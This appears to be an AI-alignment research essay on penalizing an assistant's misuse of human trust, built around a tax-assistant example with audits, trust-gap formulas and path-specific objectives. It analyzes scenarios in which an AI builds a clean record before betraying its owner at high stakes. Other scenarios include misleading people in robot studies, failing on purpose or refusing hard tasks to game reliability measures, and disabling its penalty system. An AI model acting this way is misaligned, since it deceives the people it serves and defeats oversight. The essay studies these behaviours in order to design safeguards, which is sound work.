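| What the assistant does | Owner's readiness to file unread | Loss compared with honest advice | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a correct return in the first month | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Drafts a correct return after a year | 100% | 0 | 0 |
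| Makes an honest mistake after a year | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Drafts a false return in the first month | 10% | 30 | 3 |
| Drafts a false return after a year | 100% | 30 | 30 |

This penalty is zero for an honest assistant, however much its owner trusts it. If the assistant is dishonest, the penalty grows with the owner's trust, because she is more likely to act on what it tells her. Honest mistakes are not penalized, because honest advice would have contained the same mistakes, so the penalty does nothing about an assistant that is sincere but unreliable.

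Premise 4 fails under this penalty, since the assistant can reduce the penalty to zero by being honest. It also has no reason to make deliberate mistakes to keep the owner checking, because that would itself be misuse. With a checking cost of 4, the owner could keep the 988 points that a trusted and perfect assistant gave her over 100 tasks, minus whatever it takes to enforce the penalty.

The formula is a little narrower than the definition of misuse because it leaves out deception that does no harm. Suppose the assistant falsely warns the owner of a fine to get her to keep better records, and the records save her money. The assistant has used her trust to get her to do something that honest advice might not have persuaded her to do, but it receives no penalty. Developers who object to this could penalize the deception itself.

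### Gaining trust and using it

Turner intended roughly the opposite arrangement for AUP. In January 2021, a reader asked him online how an agent under the revised formula could do anything that took several steps. If the agent's task is to make paperclips and it can only move its arm towards the wire for now, moving the arm brings no reward yet and improves the agent's position, which the formula penalizes.

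Turner replied that he wanted the agent to carry out plans with the resources it already had, and to be penalized heavily for gaining more. He compared this to exploring on foot from a point 1,050 feet above sea level while being allowed anywhere between 1,000 and 1,400 feet. He admitted that the formula didn't fully capture this and doubted that any simple formula could. He also agreed it was odd to penalize an agent for moving towards its goal, and had come to prefer a penalty on the agent's average gain in ability across many goals.

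The reader pointed out that an agent could still do enormous damage with the resources it already had. For example, it might build tiny machines that turned the whole world into paperclips. If it couldn't control the machines afterwards, and they could make nothing else, it might have gained very little power.

This objection is especially strong for trust, because a penalty on gaining trust barely affects an assistant that exploits people who trusted it from the start. A penalty on misuse applies from the first conversation, but it lets a disloyal assistant build up trust for years without penalty as long as it behaves well.

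### What a good record proves

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, explained why a disloyal adviser might behave well for a long time. In his model, a person repeatedly takes advice from an adviser whose motives she doesn't know. The adviser may be a friend who shares her interests or an enemy whose interests oppose hers, and she can judge which only by what the adviser does. Some of her decisions matter more than others.

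The friend tells the truth. The enemy weighs what it could gain from lying now against what its credibility could gain it later. When little is at stake, a lie would gain it little and reveal it as an enemy, so it tells the truth, which maintains or increases its credibility. When a decision is important enough to justify losing that credibility, it lies. Once she finds out, she stops believing it.

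Suppose a disloyal tax assistant could gain 1 point from a false figure in any ordinary return, but 50 points from bad advice when the owner sells her firm. If one lie would end her trust, falsifying an ordinary return would gain the assistant 1 point and lose it the chance at 50, so it drafts every return correctly until the sale. A loyal assistant would do the same, so their records are identical up to that day.

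This limits what the owner can learn from a good record. If she starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the assistant is disloyal, and a disloyal assistant would have behaved perfectly so far, she should still put the chance at 10% after a thousand correct answers. The record is good evidence that the assistant can do tax returns, but it gives her almost no information about what the assistant would do when she sells the firm.

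Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, give a worked example adapted from a model by the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson. A board makes the same appointment five times. Each time it can choose a safe candidate, who is always worth 0.5 to the board, or an abler one, who is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board wants and 0 if he follows the opposite policy. The board thinks there is a one in three chance that the abler candidate shares its preferences. For a single term it would choose the safe candidate, because the abler one is worth only a third on average.

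Over five terms, the board appoints the abler candidate to each of the first four as long as he follows its policy. He does so for the first three terms whether or not he is loyal, because a disloyal candidate gains more from being reappointed than from following his own policy right away. In the fourth term, a disloyal candidate betrays the board half the time, and if the board appoints him to the fifth, he always betrays it.

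After three good terms, the board still thinks there is a one in three chance that he is loyal. Only the fourth term gives it evidence of his loyalty, and a good fourth term raises the chance to just one half. The board still benefited from the uncertainty, because it got three terms worth 1 each instead of 0.5. Similarly, the tax owner benefits from a disloyal assistant's correct returns, and a misuse penalty rightly doesn't apply to them.

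Real advisers can be harder to catch than the enemy in Sobel's game. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes a later version of that game, by Bénabou and Laroque, in which even honest advisers sometimes have wrong information. A lie can then pass for an honest mistake, so an adviser may keep some of its credibility after lying. A tax assistant is usually in this position, because one wrong figure proves very little about its motives.

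Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe building trust before exploiting it as the typical pattern in this literature. Their own model concerns a spy whose target already knows it is an enemy. The spy leaves its secret information unused for a while so that the target thinks the spy knows nothing and acts more openly. There is also some evidence that people give up possible gains to protect their credibility. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) found that leaders in a joint investment experiment sometimes held back advice to invest, even though the investment might have profited them, because they wanted their followers to believe them later.

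### Robots that exploit trust

Sobel's enemy has interests opposed to those of the person it advises. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, show that a robot can exploit trust even when its interests conflict much less with the person's. In their setup, a person doesn't know a robot's objective and tries to infer it from the robot's actions. She trusts the robot if she assumes that it acts only to achieve its objective and never to influence her. This is narrower than being ready to act without checking, but it leaves her open to the same kind of exploitation.

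In their example, a person and a robot set a table over two rounds. Each can carry up to two plates per round, but they can't both carry plates at once. Each gets 1 point for every plate on the table at the end. The robot loses 0.2*u*² points for carrying *u* plates in a round, and the person loses 0.25*u*², so each would rather the other did the work.

If the person knows how little the robot minds carrying plates, the robot brings two in each round. It scores 2.4 and she scores 4. If she is trusting, the robot brings only one plate in the first round. She concludes that carrying plates must be hard for it and brings two herself in the second round. The robot then scores 2.8 and she scores 2, with three plates on the table instead of four.

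Losey and Sadigh also consider a person who realizes that the robot might be trying to mislead her. Her suspicion helps only when she has some independent knowledge of the robot's objective. If she already has good reason to think that it doesn't mind carrying plates, the trick fails and she scores 4, but if she is very uncertain about the robot, the trick still works and she scores 2.

Exploiting someone's trust doesn't always harm them. In a simulation, a person and a robot pushed a table towards a goal, each trying to save effort. A robot that modelled the person as trusting began by pulling the table away from the goal, which convinced her that it didn't care about reaching it, so she took over. This lowered the robot's total cost compared with two robots that always pushed towards the goal, but it lowered hers too. The misuse formula wouldn't penalize the robot if honest behaviour would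 have left her no better off. When the simulated people didn't learn from the robot's actions as it expected, the trick could leave the robot worse off than if it had simply pushed towards the goal.

Losey and Sadigh then tested a similar strategy on ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to keep a simulated pole balanced on a cart. A virtual robot also pushed the cart. In five trials it always helped to balance the pole, and in five others it unbalanced the pole at the start so that the volunteer would do more of the work. Half of the volunteers started with the helpful robot and the rest with the other one.

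With the misleading robot, the pole stayed upright for less of the time and the volunteers spent more of the time controlling the cart. Both robots had the goal of keeping the pole upright, but the volunteers' average agreement that this was the robot's goal fell from 5.60 on a seven-point scale with the helpful robot to 3.45 with the misleading one. Their confidence that they understood the robot's goal hardly changed, at 5.45 and 5.05, even though they had misunderstood the misleading robot.

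Ten people is a small sample, and the researchers programmed the robot's strategy. The study shows that people can fall for such a strategy but not that a robot would discover it. The plate game and the table simulation are better evidence on that point, because there the misleading behaviour came from the robot pursuing its ordinary objective, with no reward for deception.

### Deterring misuse with random audits

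The volunteers' confidence suggests that people often won't notice when an AI exploits their trust, and developers can charge only for the misuse that someone finds. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to make up for the cases that nobody catches. If an assistant weighs the penalty against what it stands to gain, misuse doesn't pay as long as

chance of detection × penalty > gain.

If the gain is 50 and the penalty is 1,000, the chance of detection must exceed 5% for the penalty to outweigh the gain on average. The same threshold applies if the assistant continues until someone catches it. With a 5% chance of detection each time, it averages 20 cases and gains 20 × 50 = 1,000, which equals the penalty.

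The owner can't detect this once she has stopped reading her returns, so detection has to come from random audits whose frequency doesn't depend on how much she trusts the assistant. For example, the filing software could pick returns at random and send them to an accountant. It should pick them only after the assistant has finished, so that the assistant can't take more care over the ones someone will check. The accountant shouldn't rely on the same assistant for the audit.

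Suppose each audit subtracts 4 points, the same as one of the owner's checks in the harder version of the example. Auditing just over 5% of tasks then subtracts about 0.2 points per task, or 2% of the value of a right answer. Over 100 tasks, the owner would finish with about 969 points instead of 988. Checking everything herself would reduce the total by 39%.

In the game that Perret and colleagues studied, a player who checked one round in ten caught an exploiter after about ten defections on average. The only punishment was that the player went back to checking every round. The audits here can be half as frequent and still deter misuse because the separate penalty of 1,000 makes even the first attempt unprofitable.

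These figures assume that an audit always recognizes misuse. If it doesn't, the auditors need to look at more tasks.

| Share of audited misuse that the auditor recognizes | Share of tasks to audit | Audit cost per task | Share of a right answer's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Just over 5% | 0.2 | 2% |
| 50% | Just over 10% | 0.4 | 4% |
| 10% | Just over 50% | 2 | 20% |
| 5% or less | No share is enough | – | – |

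A slanted recommendation is harder to recognize than a false figure in a tax return, which an auditor can check against the firm's books. Suppose three accounting programs would all suit a business owner, and the assistant always recommends the one its developer sells. Each recommendation looks reasonable on its own, so auditing one owner's conversations would probably not reveal the bias. Auditors might find it by comparing recommendations across thousands of owners.

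The calculation also assumes that the assistant weighs the penalty before it acts, which a language model may not do. A penalty during training can only discourage misuse that the model commits and the trainers catch. A model that behaved like Sobel's enemy would not misuse trust until the stakes were high, so training would never penalize it. People would at least learn from audits after deployment that something had gone wrong, even if the threat of an audit had deterred nothing.

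### Penalizing honest advice by mistake

Developers could audit fewer tasks by making the penalty heavier. With a penalty of 10,000, auditing just over 0.5% of tasks would deter a gain of 50. But auditors will sometimes mistake honest advice for misuse, and a heavier penalty makes each of those mistakes worse.

Suppose auditors wrongly find misuse in 1% of the honest work they audit. If they audit 5% of tasks and the penalty is 1,000 points, an honest assistant can expect to lose 0.05 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.5 points per task. With a tenth as many audits and ten times the penalty, it loses the same amount. At the minimum audit rate needed for deterrence, the expected loss on honest work is always the auditors' error rate times the gain from the misuse they are trying to deter. If the error rate reached 20%, an honest assistant would lose 10 points per task, as much as it earns for a correct return,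 and would do just as well by refusing to help.

Long before that, it might start avoiding advice that looks suspicious. Morris analyses an adviser who shares the decision maker's preferences but knows he suspects her of bias. A biased adviser would always recommend the same side, so this adviser damages her reputation by recommending that side, even when events prove her right. She may therefore recommend the other side, even when her information favours the first, so that he will listen to her in future. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information.

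She has good reason to worry about her reputation. Suppose her information is right 90% of the time, and the two possible answers start out equally likely. If he were certain of her loyalty, her recommendation would raise his confidence in that side from 50% to 90%. If he thought she was as likely to be biased as loyal, his confidence would rise to only about 63%.

A tax assistant could react to audits in the same way. If auditors suspected assistants of inflating deductions, an honest one might leave out an unusual deduction the owner was entitled to, and she would pay too much tax. The misuse formula counts this as a loss too, but auditors who look only for inflated deductions would miss it, so they should also check for legitimate deductions the assistant left out.

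Morris doesn't conclude that people should ignore an adviser's reputation, since concern for it also restrains biased advisers and helps people learn which ones are biased. Any of these effects can be the largest. Audits probably have competing effects too. They should work best where the auditor can compare advice with the right answer instead of guessing at the assistant's motives.

### Deciding when someone is worse off

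A misuse penalty requires a judgment about what is good for the person, so it gives up the neutrality about human values that Turner wanted and Shah doubted was possible. For tax returns the judgment is often easy, since the owner wants to pay only what the law requires. But the same cautious return could leave one owner worse off, because they wanted to claim every arguable deduction, and another better off, because they would rather pay a little extra than risk a dispute with the tax authority.

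Losey and Sadigh's misleading robot is a harder case. They suggest that misleading behaviour could be useful in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much leaves the patient with too little to do. A robot that pretended to be less helpful might get the patient to exercise more and recover faster. Whether the patient is worse off depends on how much they value recovery compared with honesty about what the robot is doing.

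Developers could avoid some of these disputes by using the person's own choices as the standard. They would ask what she would have done if the assistant had told her everything it knew, and penalize the assistant for steering her away from that. Developers wouldn't need a theory of what is good for her, but they would have to predict what she would have done after a conversation that never took place. That is easier to predict when she asks about a tax deduction than when she asks whether to end her marriage.

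### Permissions that stay with one task

Even a perfect audit can't deter misuse if the gain is larger than any penalty. If bad advice about the sale of the firm would earn the assistant 5,000 points and the heaviest available penalty is 1,000, the assistant would give that advice even if it were certain to be caught. Audits also can't deter an assistant that can avoid the penalty, for example by disabling the system that imposes it. If the act is irreversible, finding out afterwards doesn't help much either.

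Developers can respond by limiting how much any one act can achieve. A year of good tax returns might earn the assistant permission to file returns, but not to make payments or move the owner's savings. Each kind of task would then need its own record and its own audit rate. If the maximum penalty is 1,000, the audit rate must be just over 5% for filing returns, where the possible gain is 50, and just over 30% for paying suppliers, where it is 300. The owner would have to approve every transfer from her savings herself, because the gain there might be 5,000.

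These limits sacrifice little usefulness if the assistant never needed the wider permissions. They also prevent it from using a long record on minor tasks to gain authority over major ones. But the owner's trust may not stay within those limits. An owner who likes the assistant's tax advice may also ask it about investments, then move her savings herself because it told her to. Permissions limit only what the assistant can do directly, so its advice on important decisions still needs some independent check.

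The owner could also widen the permissions gradually. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, model a series of decisions in which the person receiving advice may secretly be biased, so the result applies to an AI adviser only by analogy. If the possible conflict of interest is large, the best arrangement for both parties starts with low stakes and raises them over time. The biased party then has a reason to behave well because the more important decisions are still to come. The larger the possible conflict, the smaller the first decisions should be and the faster the stakes should grow.

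This arrangement gets a biased party to behave well for a while, but it doesn't remove the bias, and in the last round that party has no later rounds to gain from by behaving well. Because the stakes keep growing, the last round is also the most important. That may be acceptable between a manufacturer and a retailer, one of the paper's examples, but it is more dangerous for an AI system if the final stage involves something people can't undo. Developers could still start small, but they would need to stop raising the stakes before the possible gain from misuse reached the penalty.

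### Removing the reason to seek influence

Audits and permissions leave a disloyal assistant with a reason to build trust and try to use it to deflect suspicion. Another approach changes the objective so that the assistant gains nothing by influencing people in certain ways. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) for parts of the world they call delicate. A part is delicate if designers would struggle to specify what they want for it and an agent could easily do harm by trying to influence it. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs.

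The method starts with a diagram of causes and effects. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if the diagram contains a path from its action, through that thing, to its reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects such paths to intention, proving that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if a path of this kind runs through it. The designers remove the paths that pass through the delicate part by changing how they score each action. Instead of

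*U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)),

the reward for action *a* when the delicate part *Z* responds to it, they use

*U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*)),

the reward *a* would bring if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default action *ā*.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path would give 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them. The researchers treat the person's position as delicate and score every plan as if the person stayed where they were, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. The agent still takes the short path if the person falls in for some other reason, so it can respond to changes in the person's position without having a reason to cause them.

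The tax assistant's designers could treat the owner's trust as delicate. In the earlier example, the assistant earned 1 point at once for its tax answer and 1 more over later exchanges because the answer built trust, for a total of 2. Suppose flattery earns only 0.9 at once but builds twice as much trust, for a total of 2.9. An agent that maximizes the total would flatter her. If the score leaves out whatever comes through changes in trust, the honest answer scores 1 and flattery scores 0.9, so the assistant answers honestly. It also gains nothing by making mistakes to keep trust low, because lower trust doesn't improve its score. Her trust can still grow as a side effect of good work, and the assistant isn't penalized when it does.

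This could also make a good record more informative. A disloyal assistant that gains nothing from future trust has no reason to behave well while it waits for a better opportunity. It would take even a small gain immediately, while the owner is still reading her returns and little is at stake. But it would also have no reason to fear losing her trust, so only audits and penalties could deter it.

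The method can't prevent every lie, because useful advice has to change what the owner believes. If designers treated all of her beliefs as delicate, the assistant would gain nothing by telling her about a deduction she had missed. So they have to leave the path through her beliefs about tax law open, and a false statement about tax law could influence her through the same path. Path-specific objectives can remove the reason to build trust for later use, but designers still need a separate penalty for misusing trust the assistant already has.

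Farquhar and colleagues tested a similar distinction in a simulated article recommender. They assumed that it is wrong to try to change what people like but fine to earn their loyalty with good recommendations, so they treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty. Their method slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing recommendation accuracy, and loyalty changed about as much as before. The method added less than 15% to the training time.

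Some drift remained, however, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Even random recommendations changed their preferences. Removing the incentive to influence people protects them only if the side effects of ordinary behaviour are harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues think would be hard to prove. They give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content is also radicalizing.

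The method would also be difficult to apply to a real assistant. The designers would need a causal model of how advice affects trust and how trust affects later rewards. Beyond a single step, they couldn't determine the effects along one causal path from experiments alone, so they would need a simulation or further assumptions. They would also need to observe the owner's trust at least partly. Filing software can record whether she opened a draft before submitting it, but not whether she read the figures.

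## Penalizing the gap between trust and reliability

A penalty on the trust gap applies to any trust in the assistant that exceeds its reliability. It therefore covers honest mistakes, which a penalty on misuse leaves out however many the assistant makes.

In 1997 the human factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished between people relying on automation too much, which they called misuse, and people neglecting automation that could help them, which they called disuse. In 2004 John Lee and Katrina See argued that people's trust in a system should match what it can actually do. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, which builds on their model, points out that people who trust too little miss out on useful help. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has made a similar point about public life, where she thinks the aim should be well-placed trust and not simply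 more of it. On this view, it is a mistake to penalize every gain in trust as a danger.

### How the charge works

The charge is equal to the trust gap, or to zero if the gap is negative:

charge = max(0, trust − reliability)

Trust and reliability both run from 0 to 1. If the owner would file 95% of the drafts unread, her trust is 0.95. If 70% of the drafts are correct, the assistant's reliability is 0.70, and the penalty applies to the difference of 0.25.

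| Assistant | Reliability | Owner's trust | Gap | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, with a long record | 1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Always right, but new to her | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Right 70% of the time | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The same assistant after it improves | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The same assistant after it admits its limits | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

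Premise 4 fails under this penalty because an unreliable assistant can reduce the penalty by becoming more reliable, and one that is always right incurs none. The penalty also applies to trust that users already have when they start, which AUP mostly leaves unpenalized. If new users believe everything an assistant tells them, the assistant incurs the penalty from the first day, so it has a reason to explain its limits before it makes its first mistake.

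The penalty applies only when people trust the assistant too much. If it also applied when they trusted the assistant too little, the assistant would have an incentive to win their trust, and flattery might be the easiest way to do that. The assistant's ordinary reward already gives it enough reason to show its owner that its work is good, because her caution makes it less useful to her.

An assistant that admits its limits helps the owner most when it tells her which answers are doubtful. Suppose it gets 70 of 100 drafts right and flags 50 as doubtful. Twenty-two of the flagged drafts are right, as are 48 of the others. With the earlier payoffs and 4 points deducted for each draft she checks, she would finish with 100 points if she filed everything unread, 300 if she checked everything, and 460 if she checked only the flagged drafts. Closing the gap between her trust and the assistant's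 reliability makes its answers more useful to her, even though they are no more accurate.

This works only if the assistant can tell which of its answers are doubtful. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration and discrimination separately in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and it discriminates well if it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. An assistant that said it was 70% sure of every draft, and got 70% of them right, would be perfectly calibrated, but the owner wouldn't know which drafts to read.

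Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on a customer service test, but not on a test of general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Current models may therefore be better at estimating how often they are wrong than at identifying when they are wrong.

A more basic problem with the formula is that the right level of trust isn't always equal to reliability. As the earlier example showed, an owner whose assistant is right 90% of the time should file everything unread if a check costs 4, but the assistant would receive a penalty of 0.10 for her full trust. If a check costs 1, she should check every draft, but the assistant isn't penalized as long as her trust stays at or below 0.90.

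Developers could avoid both errors by measuring trust as her own estimate of how often the assistant is right, rather than her readiness to file its work unread. The penalty would then correct her beliefs and leave her to decide whether to check. Some people already adjust that decision to the stakes. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 11% of survey participants described adapting their trust to the situation. One trusted the answers completely when a mistake would be acceptable, but only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct.

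### Tracking the gap during a conversation

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimates the signed gap as people use it. The system records over-trust when trust exceeds the machine's score by more than a threshold, and under-trust when trust falls short by more than that threshold. The thresholds were 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring, so that the system reacts sooner where mistakes could do more harm.

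The estimate of a person's trust depended mostly on whether they accepted each answer, and less on their own ratings. The machine's score changed when a researcher recorded something good or bad about the next answer without the participant's knowledge. Sometimes the researcher also inserted a flaw.

Fifteen people used the chatbot for a total of 144 steps, 55 of which counted as over-trust. In one session on a legal task, a participant's trust had reached 0.876 when an inserted flaw lowered the chatbot's score to 0.492, leaving a gap of 0.384. At the next step, the participant's trust fell to 0.650 and the gap to 0.158. Part of the 0.384 gap arose because the chatbot's score changed before the participant had seen the flawed answer. A penalty calculated at that moment would have counted against the assistant trust that the participant had not yet had a chance to withdraw.

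The person's trust did not change after 16 of the 25 flaws. A standing warning to verify the output also had little effect, leaving trust unchanged on 21 of the 26 over-trust steps where it appeared alone.

Corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases of over-trust where the researchers used them. But in three of those cases trust rose, and the gap narrowed only because a correction raised the machine's score even more. This might be the right result if the answers had improved, but the researchers assigned the scores themselves and did not measure how often the answers were right.

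This choice can determine whether trust counts as too low or too high. Ding and colleagues began every session with a machine score of 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general benchmark. Participants' trust began at 0.658 on average, so every session opened in under-trust. The standard message for under-trust told people that the system performed well in general and that they could rely on it. If the model had been right on only half of these particular tasks, the same people would have been trusting it too much, but a one-sided penalty based on the benchmark score would not have applied until their trust passed 0.925.

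Ding and colleagues concluded that such a system should start from evidence about the kind of task at hand, or make no judgment until it has enough.

### Experiments on reducing over-reliance

An assistant facing this penalty would need ways to lower unwarranted trust. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues studied cognitive forcing functions, which are design features that make people think before they accept advice, for example by having them commit to their own answer first. These features reduced over-reliance. But the alignment tax depends on whether people still accept good advice. An intervention that makes people reject good and bad advice alike has much the same drawback as a penalty on all trust.

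Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both effects in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and could revise their answer. The researchers arranged for about half of the advice on the logic questions to be wrong.

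One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the advice followed by a reminder to verify it. A third saw the advice with the words the model had been less certain of highlighted, and a fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer. The table covers the logic questions where the advice disagreed with the participant's first answer.

| Form of advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice |
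|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% |

All three changes reduced how much bad advice people followed, but only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of good advice followed to bad. Justified reliance rose from 66% to 71% with the reminder. That rise could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the reminder reduced justified reliance.

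Leaving out the final answer did not improve that ratio on the jars. It reduced the share of people who moved at all towards bad advice from 85% to 57%, but also reduced the share who moved towards good advice from 91% to 67%. Relative to the time they had spent on their first answer, people took nearly twice as long over this advice as over the plain version. Participants rated the advice as less helpful with any of the three changes, and Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see every time.

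Whether an intervention is worth its drawbacks depends on how reliable the assistant is. Suppose we apply the tax payoffs to the results for highlighting, count rejected advice as worth nothing, and assume highlighting has the same effect however often the advice is right. If half of 100 disputed answers are right, highlighting prevents 9 bad decisions worth −20 each and loses 7 good ones worth 10 each, a net gain of 110 points. If 90 of the 100 are right, it prevents only about 2 bad decisions and loses about 13 good ones, a net loss of 90 points. Highlighting breaks even when about 72% of the answers are right.

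A gap penalty has an advantage over requiring the same warnings from every assistant, because it accounts for how reliable each assistant is. If the owner's trust is 0.90, an assistant that is right half the time has a gap of 0.40 and a strong reason to highlight its doubts. An assistant that is right 90% of the time has no gap and doesn't need to warn her.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tried interventions that appeared only when a person's trust in an AI was very high or very low. Graduates answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time, or 64% in an overconfident version. After each of 30 problems, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Without any intervention, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8%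 when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

When a participant's trust was above 8, the AI added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. This reduced over-reliance at those moments by 10–23%. The sum of two error rates, following bad advice and rejecting good advice, fell by 19–36%, so any loss of justified reliance was smaller than the reduction in over-reliance. A forced ten-second pause also reduced this sum on the science questions. Pausing on all 100 of the owner's tasks would take about 17 minutes, far less than reading all the drafts.

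The timing of these interventions mattered. When the AI gave reasons against its own answer every time, the benefit was smaller, and with the overconfident AI, people whose trust was high did worse than with no reasons at all. But timing the interventions well requires an estimate of how much people trust the system. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the interactions alone. None scored above 0.5 at detecting high or low trust on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. An assistant might therefore have to keep asking its users how much they trust it.

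The interventions also responded to high trust regardless of the AI's reliability. That was reasonable for an AI that was right 71% of the time, but an almost perfect assistant that used them would cast doubt on good answers. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing trust with the AI's actual trustworthiness instead, as the gap penalty does.

Telling people about a system's limits in advance seems to achieve less. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, had 418 people in the UK rate an AI's assessments of 15 images of skin lesions. Before they began, one group learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction even though the lesion was the same. This group rated individual predictions differently from people who had seen no examples in some comparisons, but not all. The two groups' general trust in the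 system did not differ after the researchers adjusted for earlier differences.

Participants' trust also showed no sign of becoming better calibrated over the 15 cases, but they never learned the true diagnoses. The set of cases they saw explained about 31% of the variation in how closely their ratings matched the AI's performance, and the information they got beforehand added only about 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how well the AI was doing. But some of the 31% is automatic, because the AI performance used for comparison also varied between the sets. The study measured stated trust, not reliance, so it can't show whether the disclosure made people reject good advice.

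### Measuring reliability and resisting manipulation

The best results in these experiments came when people learned the right answer after every problem. The owner with the tax question rarely does, and Jones and colleagues found that without such feedback, trust barely follows accuracy. Developers face the same difficulty, because they can't penalize trust that exceeds the assistant's reliability if they don't know how reliable it is.

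Random audits would provide an estimate of reliability. If accountants audit 100 returns and find 70 correct, the true share of correct returns is probably between about 61% and 79%. Narrowing that range to about three percentage points either way would take about 900 audits. One owner could never supply that many, but developers could pool the results from many owners. The pooled average might still be wrong for a firm with unusual accounts.

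An average also doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed. One assistant might always succeed on 70% of its tasks and always fail on the rest, while another has a 70% chance of success on every attempt at any task. Rabanser and colleagues give each task a consistency score of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated attempts that succeed, and then average the scores. The first assistant would score 1 and the second 0.16. The gap formula doesn't distinguish between them, although the owner could learn which of the first assistant's drafts to check.

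Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all the models they tested, and many gave worse results when the same instructions were worded differently. A record gathered from one group of users may therefore not hold for users who phrase their questions differently.

An assistant could also improve its record by refusing hard tasks. In the earlier example, refusing the 50 doubtful drafts would raise its reliability from 70% to 96%. If each check took away 1 point, the owner would end up with 440 points, 28% less than the 610 she could have had by checking those drafts. The assistant's ordinary reward for completing tasks would discourage such refusals, provided the penalty was not too heavy. Developers could also calculate the gap separately for each kind of task, so that a good record on simple returns would not offset excessive trust in complicated ones.

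An assistant could also reduce the penalty by influencing how its reliability is measured. If developers counted a draft as right whenever the owner was satisfied with it, an assistant that persuaded her its mistakes were correct would raise both her trust and its measured reliability, and no gap would appear. Developers therefore have to estimate reliability from audits or test cases with known answers. Rabanser and colleagues warn that agents can score well on these measures too while the faults behind their failures remain, which is a reason to keep changing the tests.

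Deliberate mistakes can also narrow the gap. The robot described by Chen and colleagues could fail on purpose when a person trusted it too much, which is almost exactly what this penalty rewards. Suppose an assistant's reliability is 0.70 and its owner's trust in it is 0.95. If it makes one extra mistake in 100 tasks and she notices, its reliability falls to 0.69, but her trust might fall to 0.85, which would shrink the gap from 0.25 to 0.16.

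Penalizing the gap gives fewer assistants a reason to fail than penalizing all trust does, because an assistant that deserves its owner's trust gains nothing from failing. An unreliable assistant could also lower her trust by admitting its limits, which would be better for her. Developers can make failing less attractive by also penalizing misuse of trust.

### A good record and bad aims

People can trust an assistant in two ways. Competence trust is the belief that it can do the task. Alignment trust is the belief that it is trying to do what the person wants and is not pursuing some other aim. Reliability is mainly evidence of competence. Rabanser and colleagues, who measure reliability more broadly, similarly note that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while its goals conflict with its user's.

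After 1,000 correct returns, the owner can be 95% confident that the assistant's failure rate is below about 0.3%, as long as the next return is like the ones before it. This assumes that the assistant fails at a constant rate *p* and that the returns are independent. The chance of completing 1,000 returns without a failure is then (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%.

The guarantee doesn't cover the sale of her firm. Sobel's disloyal adviser would produce the same 1,000 correct returns while it waited for a decision important enough to lie about. During that time its reliability would be 1, and if the owner's trust were 0.95, it would incur no penalty.

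The assistant might not be penalized afterwards either. One piece of ruinous advice after 1,000 good returns lowers its reliability only to 0.999, which is still above her trust. Even if her trust had risen to 1, the penalty would be just 0.001. The formula counts the bad advice on the sale as one mistake among 1,001, although that advice might cost her more than all the returns had saved.

Keeping a separate record for each kind of task would prevent the returns from hiding the failure, but the assistant would have no record on business sales when she needed one. A cautious developer could set reliability at zero for any kind of task without a record. The assistant would then be penalized for any trust she placed in its advice on the sale, which would give it a reason to suggest that she consult someone else. A disloyal assistant might accept the penalty if it stood to gain enough from the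 sale.

Setting reliability at zero also brings back the original penalty on all trust, since an honest assistant would be penalized as much as a disloyal one. But the assistant would become less useful only for unfamiliar decisions. For something as important as selling her firm, the owner would probably want a second opinion anyway.

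## Penalizing only dependence that people would reject or could not undo

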